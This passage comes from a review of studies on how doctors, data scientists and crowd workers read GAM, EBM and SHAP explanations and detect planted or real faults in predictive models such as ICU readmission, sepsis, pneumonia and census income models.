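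Data scientists also learned to use shape plots quickly. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive display for GAMs without pair terms, and watched twelve professional data scientists at Microsoft use it. Half of them had only a year's experience with machine learning. The display linked the shape plots to a chart that added up the contributions to a single prediction, and to a table of all the cases. In 90-minute sessions, participants explored models of small data sets, such as ones on house prices or heart disease. They spent five minutes on their own hypotheses about a model, then answered about ten set questions while thinking aloud.

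All twelve participants answered the questions successfully, but they were not asked whether anything was wrong with the model, and no comparison group used a different display. The least experienced participants preferred explanations of single predictions, while more expert ones used the shape plots more. A novice using this display might therefore overlook a fault like the asthma effect, which is easiest to see across all patients.

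### Deciding which terms to keep

After reading each plot, the Münster doctors said whether they would include that term in the model. Hegselmann and colleagues measured the doctors' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more often than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). It would have been 1 if all twelve doctors had kept the four terms that fitted medical knowledge and rejected the four that contradicted it.

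The researchers had expected the doctors to disagree, and they think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted many terms and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their medical knowledge. The researchers' own labels were also less certain than labels for planted errors would have been, because they had found it hard to decide which of the 68 terms contradicted medical knowledge. A doctor who kept one of the four suspect terms had not necessarily missed an error, because a term can contradict medical knowledge and still improve predictions of who will die, as the asthma case showed.

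Two years later the group tried reviewing a whole model as a team. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, trained an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Their data covered 15,589 stays in Münster, 5.7 per cent of which were followed by readmission or death within that time. To keep the review manageable, they automatically reduced 1,423 possible features to 80 curves and five pair terms.

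The reviewers were a senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer. They agreed in advance on four kinds of problem to look for, then went through all 85 terms in four hours, about three minutes per term.

| Problem | Terms with this problem | Terms removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unequal care | 0 | 0 |
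| Reflects how the data came about | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has an effect the team could not interpret | 17 | 10 |

Some terms had more than one problem, so the columns add up to more than the number of terms. The team found problems in 33 terms, removed 18 of them and kept the other 15. They removed a term only if the problem was clear and would affect a considerable number of patients. They admit that this rule is vague and expect that other reviewers would have chosen differently.

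The team most often removed a term because they could not interpret it, which is different from catching an error. They removed all five pair terms for this reason, although these ranked as the five most important terms in the model. One combined age with the variability of base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. The team saw that risk was high for patients over 71 whose base excess varied a lot, but could not work out what this meant for patient care.

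The zero for unequal care is not strong evidence that the model treated everyone fairly. For example, the automatic selection had left out the patient's sex, so there was no sex curve to inspect. The 52 terms that drew no comment also can't be scored as correct passes or missed faults, because nobody had planted faults in the model.

The effect on accuracy depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Hegselmann and colleagues mainly used the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. It is high when the patients a model ranks as most at risk do return. A model that guesses at random would score about the share of patients who return, roughly 0.06 here.

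| Model | Area under precision-recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| EBM before review, 85 terms | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| EBM before review, without the five pair terms | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| EBM after review, 67 terms | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with all 1,423 features | 0.123 | 0.665 |

The reviewed model beats the 85-term model on both measures, but so does the 80-term model, which drops only the pair terms. The reviewed model also drops another 13 terms, which lowered the first measure slightly and left the second almost unchanged. The first measure had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so these small differences could be noise. The review did not clearly harm accuracy, but a routine test of the model with and without pair terms would have led to the same improvement. Reducing the model to a reviewable size may have lowered accuracy more. An EBM with all 1,423 features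 scored 0.151 on the first measure, though only 0.652 on the second.

### When a suspicious curve is an error

The clearest problem the review found involved partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One of its curves lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest value over the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. Histograms showing how many patients had each value helped the team recognise that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The pattern came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not hold for future patients, so the team removed all five clotting-time curves.

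The change of procedure, which the laboratory could confirm, gave the team a reason to distrust the curves without relying on medical intuition. The twelve doctors in the 2020 study had less information, because the researchers had left histograms and confidence intervals out of the plots to keep them simple. The researchers had also noticed 157 implausible measurements while studying the plots, and had removed them before the doctors saw the model.

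Most odd curves in the readmission model had no such explanation. The age curve had a peak at 60 that the team could not explain but kept. Hegselmann and colleagues report that the reviewers tended to explain curves without clear evidence. The reviewers also relied more on the model when they found a term harder to interpret, whereas a safety review calls for relying on it less.

Hohman and colleagues similarly found that data scientists used the model to confirm what they already believed, and came to trust it as it did so. The participants were "eager to rationalize explanations" without first asking whether the explanations were correct. Hohman and colleagues do not say how many participants did this, and the models had no planted errors to show whether the rationalisations were wrong. Still, someone who can think of a plausible reason for an odd curve may stop looking for a fault.

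Readers can also reject a curve on thin evidence. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool for redrawing shape plots. A physician on the team had trained a model on the records of 26,564 children to predict whether a child would be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used the tool on that model. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, so some treatment came too late to count in the data. If so, the dip reflected the timing of treatment rather than any greater safety for the children. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, but they flattened the dip without reporting any check of the treatment times.

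In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) traced a suspicious curve back to individual cases. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict lateral spreading, in which shaking makes wet ground slide sideways. The model lowered the predicted risk where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres below the surface. Engineers expect the reverse, because shallow groundwater saturates more of the soil.

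Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just two of them, compared with 42 per cent of sites in the whole data set. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had kept the other 19 stable. In that case the curve described the 21 sites correctly but would be dangerous to rely on at a place with shallow groundwater and looser soil. The small number of sites shows how little evidence supported the curve, but someone would have to examine the soil at those sites to find out why so few had moved.

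Hsiao and colleagues built their own model and did not test whether other engineers would notice the fault. The physician who repaired the sepsis model was not an outside reader either.

### Redrawing the curves

GAM Changer runs in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it, replace it with a straight line or set it to zero. Another command makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. If step $b$ of the curve has height $f_b$ and contains $n_b$ patients, the command for a rising curve looks for new heights $h_b$ that minimise

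$$\sum_b n_b\,(h_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to } h_1 \le h_2 \le \dots$$

This is called isotonic regression. For example, if a step with 100 patients has a height of 0.5 and the next, with 300 patients, has a height of 0.3, the command sets both to 0.35, which is closer to the step with more patients.

Choosing between these commands can take medical knowledge. In the sepsis model, the risk fluctuated as children's breathing became faster than normal. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations but also a plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician's team used isotonic regression instead, which preserved the plateau.

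Other edits depended on which mistakes the physician considered worse. The model's predicted risk fell again at very low blood pressures, where few children had readings and many of those were probably errors. The team raised the predicted risk for all children in this range because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

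The team also edited a model trained on the pneumonia records. A machine-learning researcher made the changes in consultation with a physician. They deleted the asthma term and changed the age curve in two places. The predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89 percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87, and the team replaced the jump with a gradual rise starting at 81. The predicted risk also fell sharply after 100, to about that of someone 30 years younger. The drop might have been due to the small number of patients that old, or people who live that long might be unusually resilient. Wang and colleagues say that finding out would require causal experiments. They levelled the curve anyway, because the physicians feared that very old patients would otherwise be denied care.

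Several features of the tool guard against harmful edits. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all loaded patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. Levelling the age curve affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded and produced two new false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool also compares the affected patients with everyone else, and in this case a disproportionate number were women. It keeps a history of edits in which users can record their reasons. Users can undo any edit and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

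These safeguards help users notice accidents and side effects, but they can't show whether the medical reasoning behind an edit is correct. The pneumonia model's accuracy was measured on a sample of its own training patients, so a justified repair of the asthma term would appear to reduce accuracy. Accuracy also reveals very little about edits to parts of a curve with few patients. An edit that affects 28 of 5,000 patients can change overall accuracy by at most 0.0056, however wrong it is.

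In the Christchurch model, Hsiao and colleagues replaced the implausible parts of the curves with steadily rising or falling ones, and adjusted the pair terms to match. They accepted a 4 to 5 per cent loss in accuracy to make the model agree with the physics. The two groundwater faults they describe involved only 21 and 35 of about 5,100 training sites, so most of this loss presumably came from changes elsewhere in the model. Test data from the same earthquake cannot show whether the change was worthwhile, because they share whatever peculiarities produced the odd curves. Data from another earthquake would be a better test.

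Wang and colleagues also gave GAM Changer to seven data scientists recruited through the online forum of the InterpretML package. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. In one-hour sessions, they edited a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The researchers asked them to look for surprising patterns but also listed specific curves to change, so the sessions could not measure how many faults people would find by themselves. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment.

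Their reactions to one curve were more informative. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from zero to 3 per cent of income, so the model rated people with no debt as riskier than people with a little. The instructions suggested raising the score at the low end. Five participants thought the original curve made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of them raised the score anyway. One wanted a consistent trend and expected other features to capture inexperience, while the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with the change and would have consulted finance experts first. A fourth kept the rise and smoothed out some small bumps.

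Nobody in this discussion had shown that the curve was wrong, and the two who changed it thought it was probably right. Both said their work required them to remove counterintuitive patterns, because lenders have to explain their decisions to loan applicants. A lender may therefore reject an accurate curve that staff can't justify to a customer.

All seven participants had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and several already changed their models by dropping features or smoothing curves automatically. One trained many versions and chose an accurate one with the expected trends. They considered this more objective than editing by hand, but it also favours models that agree with the modeller and leaves no record of which curves the modeller rejected.

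Another participant worried that the tool would let people add "whatever relationship they want" to a model. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot stop a user from introducing bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. They planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance there.

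## Data scientists looking for six planted problems with GAMs and SHAP

When a doctor in Münster or a loan modeller using GAM Changer accepted a strange curve, nobody could tell whether they had missed an error, because nobody had established which curves were wrong. Kaur, Nori and colleagues avoided this problem in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by planting the faults themselves. They watched 11 data scientists explore a faulty model, some with a GAM's own curves and some with SHAP charts, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about the same model and charts.

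### Six faults in a census model

To find realistic faults, the researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. Five of the problems concerned the data, such as missing values or categories that change over time. The sixth was that it is hard to work out how to improve a model from a handful of its mistakes.

The researchers planted all six problems in the Adult Income data set, a public extract from the 1994 US census. Each row describes one person, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 11 participants came from an internal company mailing list and had been in their jobs for two years on average. Most did not know the data set well, and they rated their familiarity with GAMs or SHAP at about 4 out of 7.

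Six participants, chosen at random, worked with a GAM from the InterpretML package. The other five worked with SHAP charts of a LightGBM model. Everyone had a printed tutorial and a notebook where they could run their own code. They saw a bar chart of feature importance, a plot for each feature (a shape plot or a SHAP dependence plot), and explanations of single predictions. After exploring freely, they answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems.

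| Problem | What the researchers did | What they asked about | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave 10% of high earners an age of 38, the average | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| Change over time | Used data from 1994 | Whether the model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three labels for federal employees | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |
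| Redundant features | Recorded education in two columns | How each column relates to income | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bins | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | How hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Showed explanations for 20 misclassified people | How to improve accuracy | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 problems found per participant, although the counts in the table add up to 29, which would be 2.6. More than half of these detections came from two problems that hardly required the charts. The first was that the model dated from 1994, and anyone can doubt that such a model still works without looking at the curves. The second was the debugging question, where participants got credit for recognising that 20 cases were too few. The remaining four problems were faults in the data that the charts could help expose. The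 11 participants made 11 detections of these, an average of one of the four faults per person.

Some of these faults are easy to overlook because they do not produce an odd shape. The three labels for federal employees give three bars where there should be one, but a reader has to check the labels rather than the heights to notice. Redundant features make each copy look less important. Suppose a single education column would have an average contribution of 0.6, ahead of age at 0.4. An EBM trained on two copies of education would split the effect roughly equally between them, so each would have about 0.3 and rank below age. The bins for working hours hide information by forcing the model to treat a 31-hour week and a 59-hour week alike.

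### How missing ages produce a spike at 38

The age fault is the most visible of the six. It imitates the common practice of filling in missing values with the average. An example with made-up numbers shows why this can do so much harm.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 240 earn more than 50,000 dollars. Twenty of the 1,000 are 38 years old, and six of those 20 are high earners. Now 10 per cent of all high earners, 24 people of other ages, lose their real age and get 38 instead. The share of high earners at 38 changes from

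$$\frac{6}{20} = 30\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{6+24}{20+24} = \frac{30}{44} \approx 68\%$$

Among people of all other ages, the share falls only slightly, from 234 in 980 (23.9 per cent) to 210 in 956 (22.0 per cent). The shape plot therefore has a narrow spike at 38 on an otherwise ordinary curve. There are still 14 people aged 38 who are not high earners, while the number who are has risen from 6 to 30, so the odds have become five times as high. If age were the only feature, the curve would rise at 38 by

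$$\ln\frac{30}{14} - \ln\frac{6}{14} = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

The model would give a person who really is 38 a 68 per cent chance of being a high earner instead of 30 per cent. If it labels everyone above 50 per cent a high earner, it would be wrong about such people more often than not.

The spike appears only because the missing ages all belong to high earners. If ages had been missing for 10 per cent of everybody, 98 people would have moved to 38, about 23 of them high earners. The share of high earners at 38 would then have been 25 per cent, and the curve would have dipped a little. In the planted version, an age of 38 partly reveals the answer that the model is supposed to predict, which data scientists call leakage. Like the asthma pattern, it would go undetected in an accuracy test on data with the same fault.

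A reader who doubts the spike can check it quickly. In the example, 44 people are aged 38, while neighbouring ages might have about 20 people each. The spike is also exactly at the average age, which suggests that someone filled in missing ages with the average.

### Why seven of eleven accepted the spike

Only four participants expressed doubt about the age curve. One GAM user observed that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran checks, found that a comparison of averages agreed with SHAP about age, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the comparison used the same altered data as the model, so it could show that the model had learned the data correctly, which it had, but not that the data were wrong. Counting the people at each age would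 have been a better test.

Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. One did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the researchers were showing them for a reason. Many also failed to notice that the charts used different scales, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

By contrast, two participants made little use of their tool. One lost confidence after failing to understand how SHAP calculates its values, and wanted to go back and check every answer. This participant was also the one who noticed the incompatible scales.

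The participants were generally confident. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Their confidence averaged less than 5 only on the question about the 20 misclassified people, though most of them had recognised that problem.

Detection rates were low even though the scoring was lenient. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing, so participants did not have to identify the fault. They also specified in the questions which feature to look at.

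But the same scoring makes it hard to tell what the tools contributed, because the study had no fault-free version of the model to show how often people voiced doubts anyway. It also had no group without a tool, which *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added in a later experiment. The four detections of the age fault therefore do not show whether the charts helped people or distracted them. The published counts combine the two tools, so they also do not show whether GAM users caught more faults than SHAP users.

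False alarms could also do harm if explanations lead developers to reject good models. Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered an experiment on this, *No, this is not how it’s supposed to be*, in which up to 200 developers would build models of German apartment prices. Half would have SHAP charts. Half would see the real feature names, while the rest would see masked names and so have no expectations for the charts to contradict. The registry entry lists no results.

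### A repeat at a Dutch bank

Baghele (2021) repeated the first study with ten data scientists at the bank ING for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. Five of them used SHAP and five used a GAM. Baghele replaced the census data with credit records, partly because both tools' own examples use the census data, so a participant who knew the original could have spotted the changes from memory.

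The new model predicted whether applicants would repay a loan secured on their home. Baghele planted the missing-value fault in a feature that records the average age, in months, of an applicant's credit accounts. He changed the value to 78, the feature's average, for 10 per cent of the good-risk applicants, which produced a spike at 78. He planted most of the other faults in much the same way as before, but did not test change over time.

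| Problem | Noticed in Kaur and colleagues' study | Noticed in Baghele's study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Duplicate categories | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Redundant features | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| Arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

Baghele also asked about a feature with extreme values that distorted its curve, and one participant noticed. The faults that were hard to see in the first study were hard to see in this one too, except for the missing-value fault, which nearly everyone noticed. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two studies only about one time in 40 (Fisher's exact test), but this is the largest of five gaps, which makes a chance result more likely.

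Two differences between the studies could explain it. Baghele's participants answered aloud over a video call, so their passing doubts were more likely to be recorded than if they had typed their answers. The choice of feature may also have mattered, because it is easier to think of reasons why people might earn well at 38 than reasons why 78 months would be a particularly good age for a credit account.

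The nine detections also include some weak ones. One SHAP user did propose a sensible test, which was to remove the people at the spike and retrain the model. But a GAM user asked why the jump was there, called it interesting and still gave the explanation top ratings. Another SHAP user acknowledged the spike but didn't want to investigate it. Only one of the ten participants wasn't credited with a detection, so at least one of these two must have been.

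Baghele found that half of his participants noticed something odd but did not follow it up. For example, a GAM user wondered aloud whether two features for the number of credit accounts were the same feature. They were, but the participant then explained their effects differently.

Participants at the bank showed less of the uncritical trust that Kaur and colleagues had described. None of them justified an answer by citing the tool's popularity, and four wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the model's behaviour made sense. They rated their likelihood of deploying the model at an average of only 2.85 out of 7. But their caution did not depend on finding the faults. Their reasons included low accuracy, explanations they did not understand, and a lack of information about how features were correlated.

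The thesis is a useful but small check on the first study. Baghele alone coded the interviews because they were confidential, and he did not repeat the survey.

### Shuffled explanations

The survey tested whether people would object to an explanation that made no sense. Kaur and colleagues recruited participants through company mailing lists and social media, and accepted anyone who rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every open field. The remaining 197 participants averaged about 44 minutes. They saw the same data, models and tools as in the first study, but instead of being able to run code, they were shown the output of commands that earlier participants had commonly used.

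Half of the participants, roughly, saw the real explanations. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the importance chart and in the explanations of single predictions. The least important features then appeared to be the most important, and the other way round. This created four groups:

| | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 49 people | 51 people |
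| SHAP | 51 people | 46 people |

Participants answered questions about the importance chart, the age plot and two individual predictions, one correct and one wrong. Some questions tested whether they could read the charts, such as which feature ranked third on the importance chart. Participants also gave open comments, rated their confidence and judged whether the model was ready for deployment. Kaur and colleagues had registered eight outcomes before analysing the data. In the table, "no difference" means no statistically significant difference.

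| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Shuffled compared with real |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | Higher | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only when shuffled | Lower |
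| Readiness of the model for deployment | No difference | No difference |
| Any suspicion about the data or model | No difference | No difference |
| Any suspicion about the tool | No difference | No difference |

Participants had less confidence in the model when shuffling made trivial features appear to be its most important ones, and this effect was stronger with the GAM. But the model was the same as in the groups with real explanations. Only the chart labels were wrong, and confidence in the explanations did not fall significantly. Participants could hardly have known from the charts alone that the labels were the problem, because a bad model and a mislabeled chart of a good model can look the same. Either possibility was a reason to wait before deploying the model, yet the deployment ratings did not fall significantly.

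Across all four groups, 18.3 per cent of participants gave a low deployment rating and 14.2 per cent a neutral one. The other two-thirds thought the model was more ready to deploy than not. Some relied on its accuracy figures, and others made up stories to fit the charts. One participant who saw shuffled SHAP explanations decided that the combination of features "makes actual sense". Another, who saw real ones, suggested that the model was right to favour widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

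People who gave low ratings had not necessarily found a fault. Some wanted confidence intervals or more test results first. Others were suspicious of the model, and one asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" This person was in a group with shuffled explanations but had noticed the missing-value spike from the first study, which was still in the age plot. The survey recorded only whether people voiced any suspicion about the data or model, so it does not show how many noticed the spike.

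The survey does not rule out an effect of nonsense explanations on deployment. With about 50 people per group, a comparison between two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations and can easily miss a smaller one. In a later analysis of the same survey, each additional point of confidence in the model went with a deployment rating only 0.23 points higher, so even if shuffling had lowered confidence by a full point, the expected change in the rating would have been small.

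The positive results also need caution. Eight outcomes with five comparisons each make 40 tests, and Kaur and colleagues did not correct for this. If nothing had any effect, about two of the 40 would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. The drop in confidence in the model is large enough that it is unlikely to be one of these false positives ($F = 25.05$, $p < 0.001$). However, Kaur and colleagues report 101 residual degrees of freedom for that test, while an analysis of all 197 people in four groups would have 193, and they do not explain the difference.

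### Were the GAM charts easier to read?

The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so the GAM users' better accuracy and lower workload are not clear evidence for glass-box models. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use the same GAM for both groups, but the SHAP package took too long to calculate explanations for it. For the SHAP group they used LightGBM instead, which also builds its predictions from boosted trees. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.907 and 0.904.

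The two models' charts are not comparable, even though the models had similar accuracy. The GAM had no terms for pairs of features, so each of its plots showed a single curve. LightGBM can combine features, so some of the SHAP users' difficulty may have come from the more complicated model. Running SHAP on a GAM, as Bordt and von Luxburg later did, would separate the effect of the model from that of the charts.

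The researchers also had a stake in one of the tools. Three of the six (Nori, Jenkins and Caruana) had written the paper that introduced InterpretML, and five worked at Microsoft Research, which developed the EBM, according to Microsoft's page on *Interpreting Interpretability*. The team also wrote the tutorials for both tools. But they registered their comparisons in advance and got comments from Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP. Most of their findings are also unflattering to both tools, so the possible bias is a concern mainly for the comparison between GAMs and SHAP. Nobody without a stake in either tool has repeated that comparison on this scale. Baghele's GAM users reported a slightly lower workload than his SHAP users (59 against 63 out of 100), but with five people in each group, this is very weak support for the comparison's result.

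### What the scores meant

Near the end of the survey, participants described what the axes of each chart represented. Very few could explain the score axis, which appeared in every chart and was labelled "Score" for the GAM and "Shap value" for SHAP. In the age plot, this axis shows how much a given age raises or lowers the log-odds of a high income.

| Description of the score axis | Single predictions | Age plot | Importance chart |
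|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The percentages cannot be out of all 197 participants, because three people would be 1.5 per cent and four would be 2.0 per cent. The 1.9 per cent must come from a smaller number of answers, which the paper does not state. Kaur and colleagues also say they had difficulty separating a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores, so someone who wrote only "score" may have understood more than the answer showed.

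Those who misunderstood the axis often thought it showed the model's prediction or the correct label for each person. This matters most in the importance chart. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) describes such charts as makeshift because the underlying methods explain single predictions and weren't designed to give an overall view. One of Baghele's GAM users thought the bars, which don't show direction, showed only positive effects, and struggled to decide whether they were correct.

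Even people who study these tools can get the details wrong. SHAP's base value is the model's average prediction, but Baghele's thesis describes it as the model's output when every feature is zero.

A reader can see that the age curve has a spike without knowing the units, but needs the units to judge how much the spike matters. In the example above, the curve rises by 1.61. Someone who doesn't know that the axis shows log-odds may think this is small, but it means that being 38 makes the odds of a high income five times as high, which is hard to believe.

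### Experience

In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately, were more sceptical of the model and gave it lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues do not state the unit of experience in this analysis. If it was months, five more years went with a deployment rating about 1.2 points lower on the seven-point scale, after allowing for other factors such as how accurately people read the charts.

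The direct links between experience and scepticism were weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model. The paper calls both correlations strong, but squaring them shows that experience accounts for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Elsewhere the paper uses 0.5 as the threshold for a large effect. The researchers also did not register these analyses in advance, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as results.

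Individual participants did not always fit the pattern. One with only two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties and suspected that it described a very specific group of people. Another, with four years of experience, saw shuffled explanations and found no red flags. There was a clearer correlation between how well participants felt they understood the charts and how well they read them ($r = 0.49$), though confident participants could still miss a fault.

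More recent evidence makes the advantage of experience look less certain. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model of who survived the *Titanic*. They classified participants mainly by an objective test of AI knowledge, after finding that almost everyone in an earlier round of recruitment had rated themselves highly. In that round, 400 people also scored highly on the objective test, but interviews revealed that most knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded these participants and recruited through trusted networks instead. This is a reason to be cautious about online surveys that rely on people to report their own expertise.

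On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and model, the novices got 80.9 per cent right and the experts 74.2 per cent. The difference is less than one question, and scores varied so much within each group that it could easily be due to chance. But the experts showed no sign of the advantage one would expect from the earlier survey.

The two groups did work differently. Novices studied the SHAP plots closely, returned to them before answering, and tended to treat them as the truth. Even so, one novice misremembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when another had correctly read that women were. Experts skimmed the plots, wrote their own code and relied more on their expectations. Some stopped consulting SHAP once they felt they understood enough.

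Naqvi and colleagues did not plant any faults, so their study has no detection rate. Some participants did notice that the output might reflect unusual data points. Several experts took this as evidence that SHAP was unreliable, and only two recognised that the problem lay in the data or model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. In the 2020 survey, people had blamed the model when the fault was in the explanation. The experts who blamed SHAP made the opposite mistake, which could be more harmful in practice, because a data scientist who blames SHAP for a spike at age 38 may switch to another tool and leave the false ages in the data.

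## The planted missing-value error tested on lay and automated readers

Seven of the 11 data scientists accepted the spike at age 38. Either their charts contained too little information to expose it, or they did not use the information they had. To find out which, Chen, Johnson and colleagues planted the error in many income models (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022). They trained an algorithm to detect it from the models' explanations and gave the same task to 80 online crowd workers.

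### Eighty crowd workers

The workers lived in the United States or Canada and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Chen and colleagues put 20 in each of four groups. Each question was about a different income model and came with a set of scatter plots, one per attribute. In three groups, the plots showed how much each attribute contributed to the predictions for 1,000 people, according to SHAP in one group, a GAM in another and LIME in the third. The fourth group saw the models' predictions without any explanation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear model to the predictions for many slightly altered copies of a case and uses the weights as the explanation.

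Workers were told that some systems had a "bug" and were asked to decide whether each one did. They answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. Each system had an even chance of having the bug, so random guessing would be right half the time on average.

| Group | Correct answers in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | ± 11.5 |
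| GAM | 64.4% | ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 48.0% | ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | ± 5.2 |

The SHAP and GAM groups both did significantly better than the other two groups and did not differ significantly from each other. As in the 2020 study, the SHAP software could not handle the GAM, so the two groups saw explanations of different models.

The predictions-only group scored lowest, and its whole interval lies below 50 per cent, even though people with nothing useful to go on should get about half the answers right. Chen and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the workers picked up a false rule during practice. Whatever the cause, the low score makes SHAP look more helpful than it may have been, because the SHAP group beat the predictions-only group by 27 percentage points but beat chance by only 17.

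LIME probably failed because it fits a simple linear model across neighbouring ages, which can smooth away a spike that is one year wide. It did much better in a separate experiment, in which 80 workers saw the height, length and price of pieces of furniture and judged whether making a piece longer would raise its price. Those with LIME got 69.4 per cent right, compared with 41.4 per cent for SHAP, 45.7 per cent for a GAM's scores and 48.6 per cent for no explanation. A LIME weight is a slope, so it directly shows whether the price rises with length. A SHAP value compares the piece with the average, so it can be positive even where extra length would lower the price.

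### What the algorithm could detect

The crowd's scores alone do not show whether the LIME group overlooked a visible fault or had almost nothing to see. Chen and colleagues used the algorithm to tell these apart, in four steps:

1. They drew a random subset of the census data, planted the fault with a probability of one half, and trained an income model on the result.
2. They picked a number of people from the subset and recorded each person's attributes, the model's prediction and the explanation. They labelled this bundle as faulty or sound.
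3. They repeated this to get up to 1,000 labelled bundles, and trained a neural network to predict the label.
4. They tested the network on 250 new bundles.

If $z_j$ is the record of person $j$ and the bundle contains $S$ people, the network computes

$$\hat{u} = \rho\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{S} \phi(z_j)\Bigr)$$

The function $\phi$ turns each record into a list of numbers, and $\rho$ turns the sum of these lists into a verdict. The network learns both functions, and because it sums the lists, the order of the records makes no difference. It receives no instruction to look at age 38, so its accuracy on new bundles shows whether the explanations contain a signal it can learn.

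| Explanation | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

Accuracy rises with the number of people in a bundle mainly because a larger bundle is more likely to include someone recorded as 38. Chen and colleagues found that giving this age to 10 per cent of high earners did not reproduce the plots in the 2020 paper, while 30 per cent came much closer. In the made-up population of 1,000 used earlier to explain the spike, the 30 per cent version would leave 92 people recorded as 38, so a bundle of ten would include at least one of them 62 per cent of the time. A reader who answered "faulty" only on seeing a 38-year-old with a suspiciously high score would be right about 55 per cent of the time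 with one person, 81 per cent with ten and almost always with 100. The network did somewhat better than this with small bundles, so it presumably found other clues too.

Even a perfectly attentive reader is therefore unlikely to find this fault in an explanation of a single prediction. To find it, a data scientist needs to see many cases at once, which both the 2020 study and the crowd experiment allowed.

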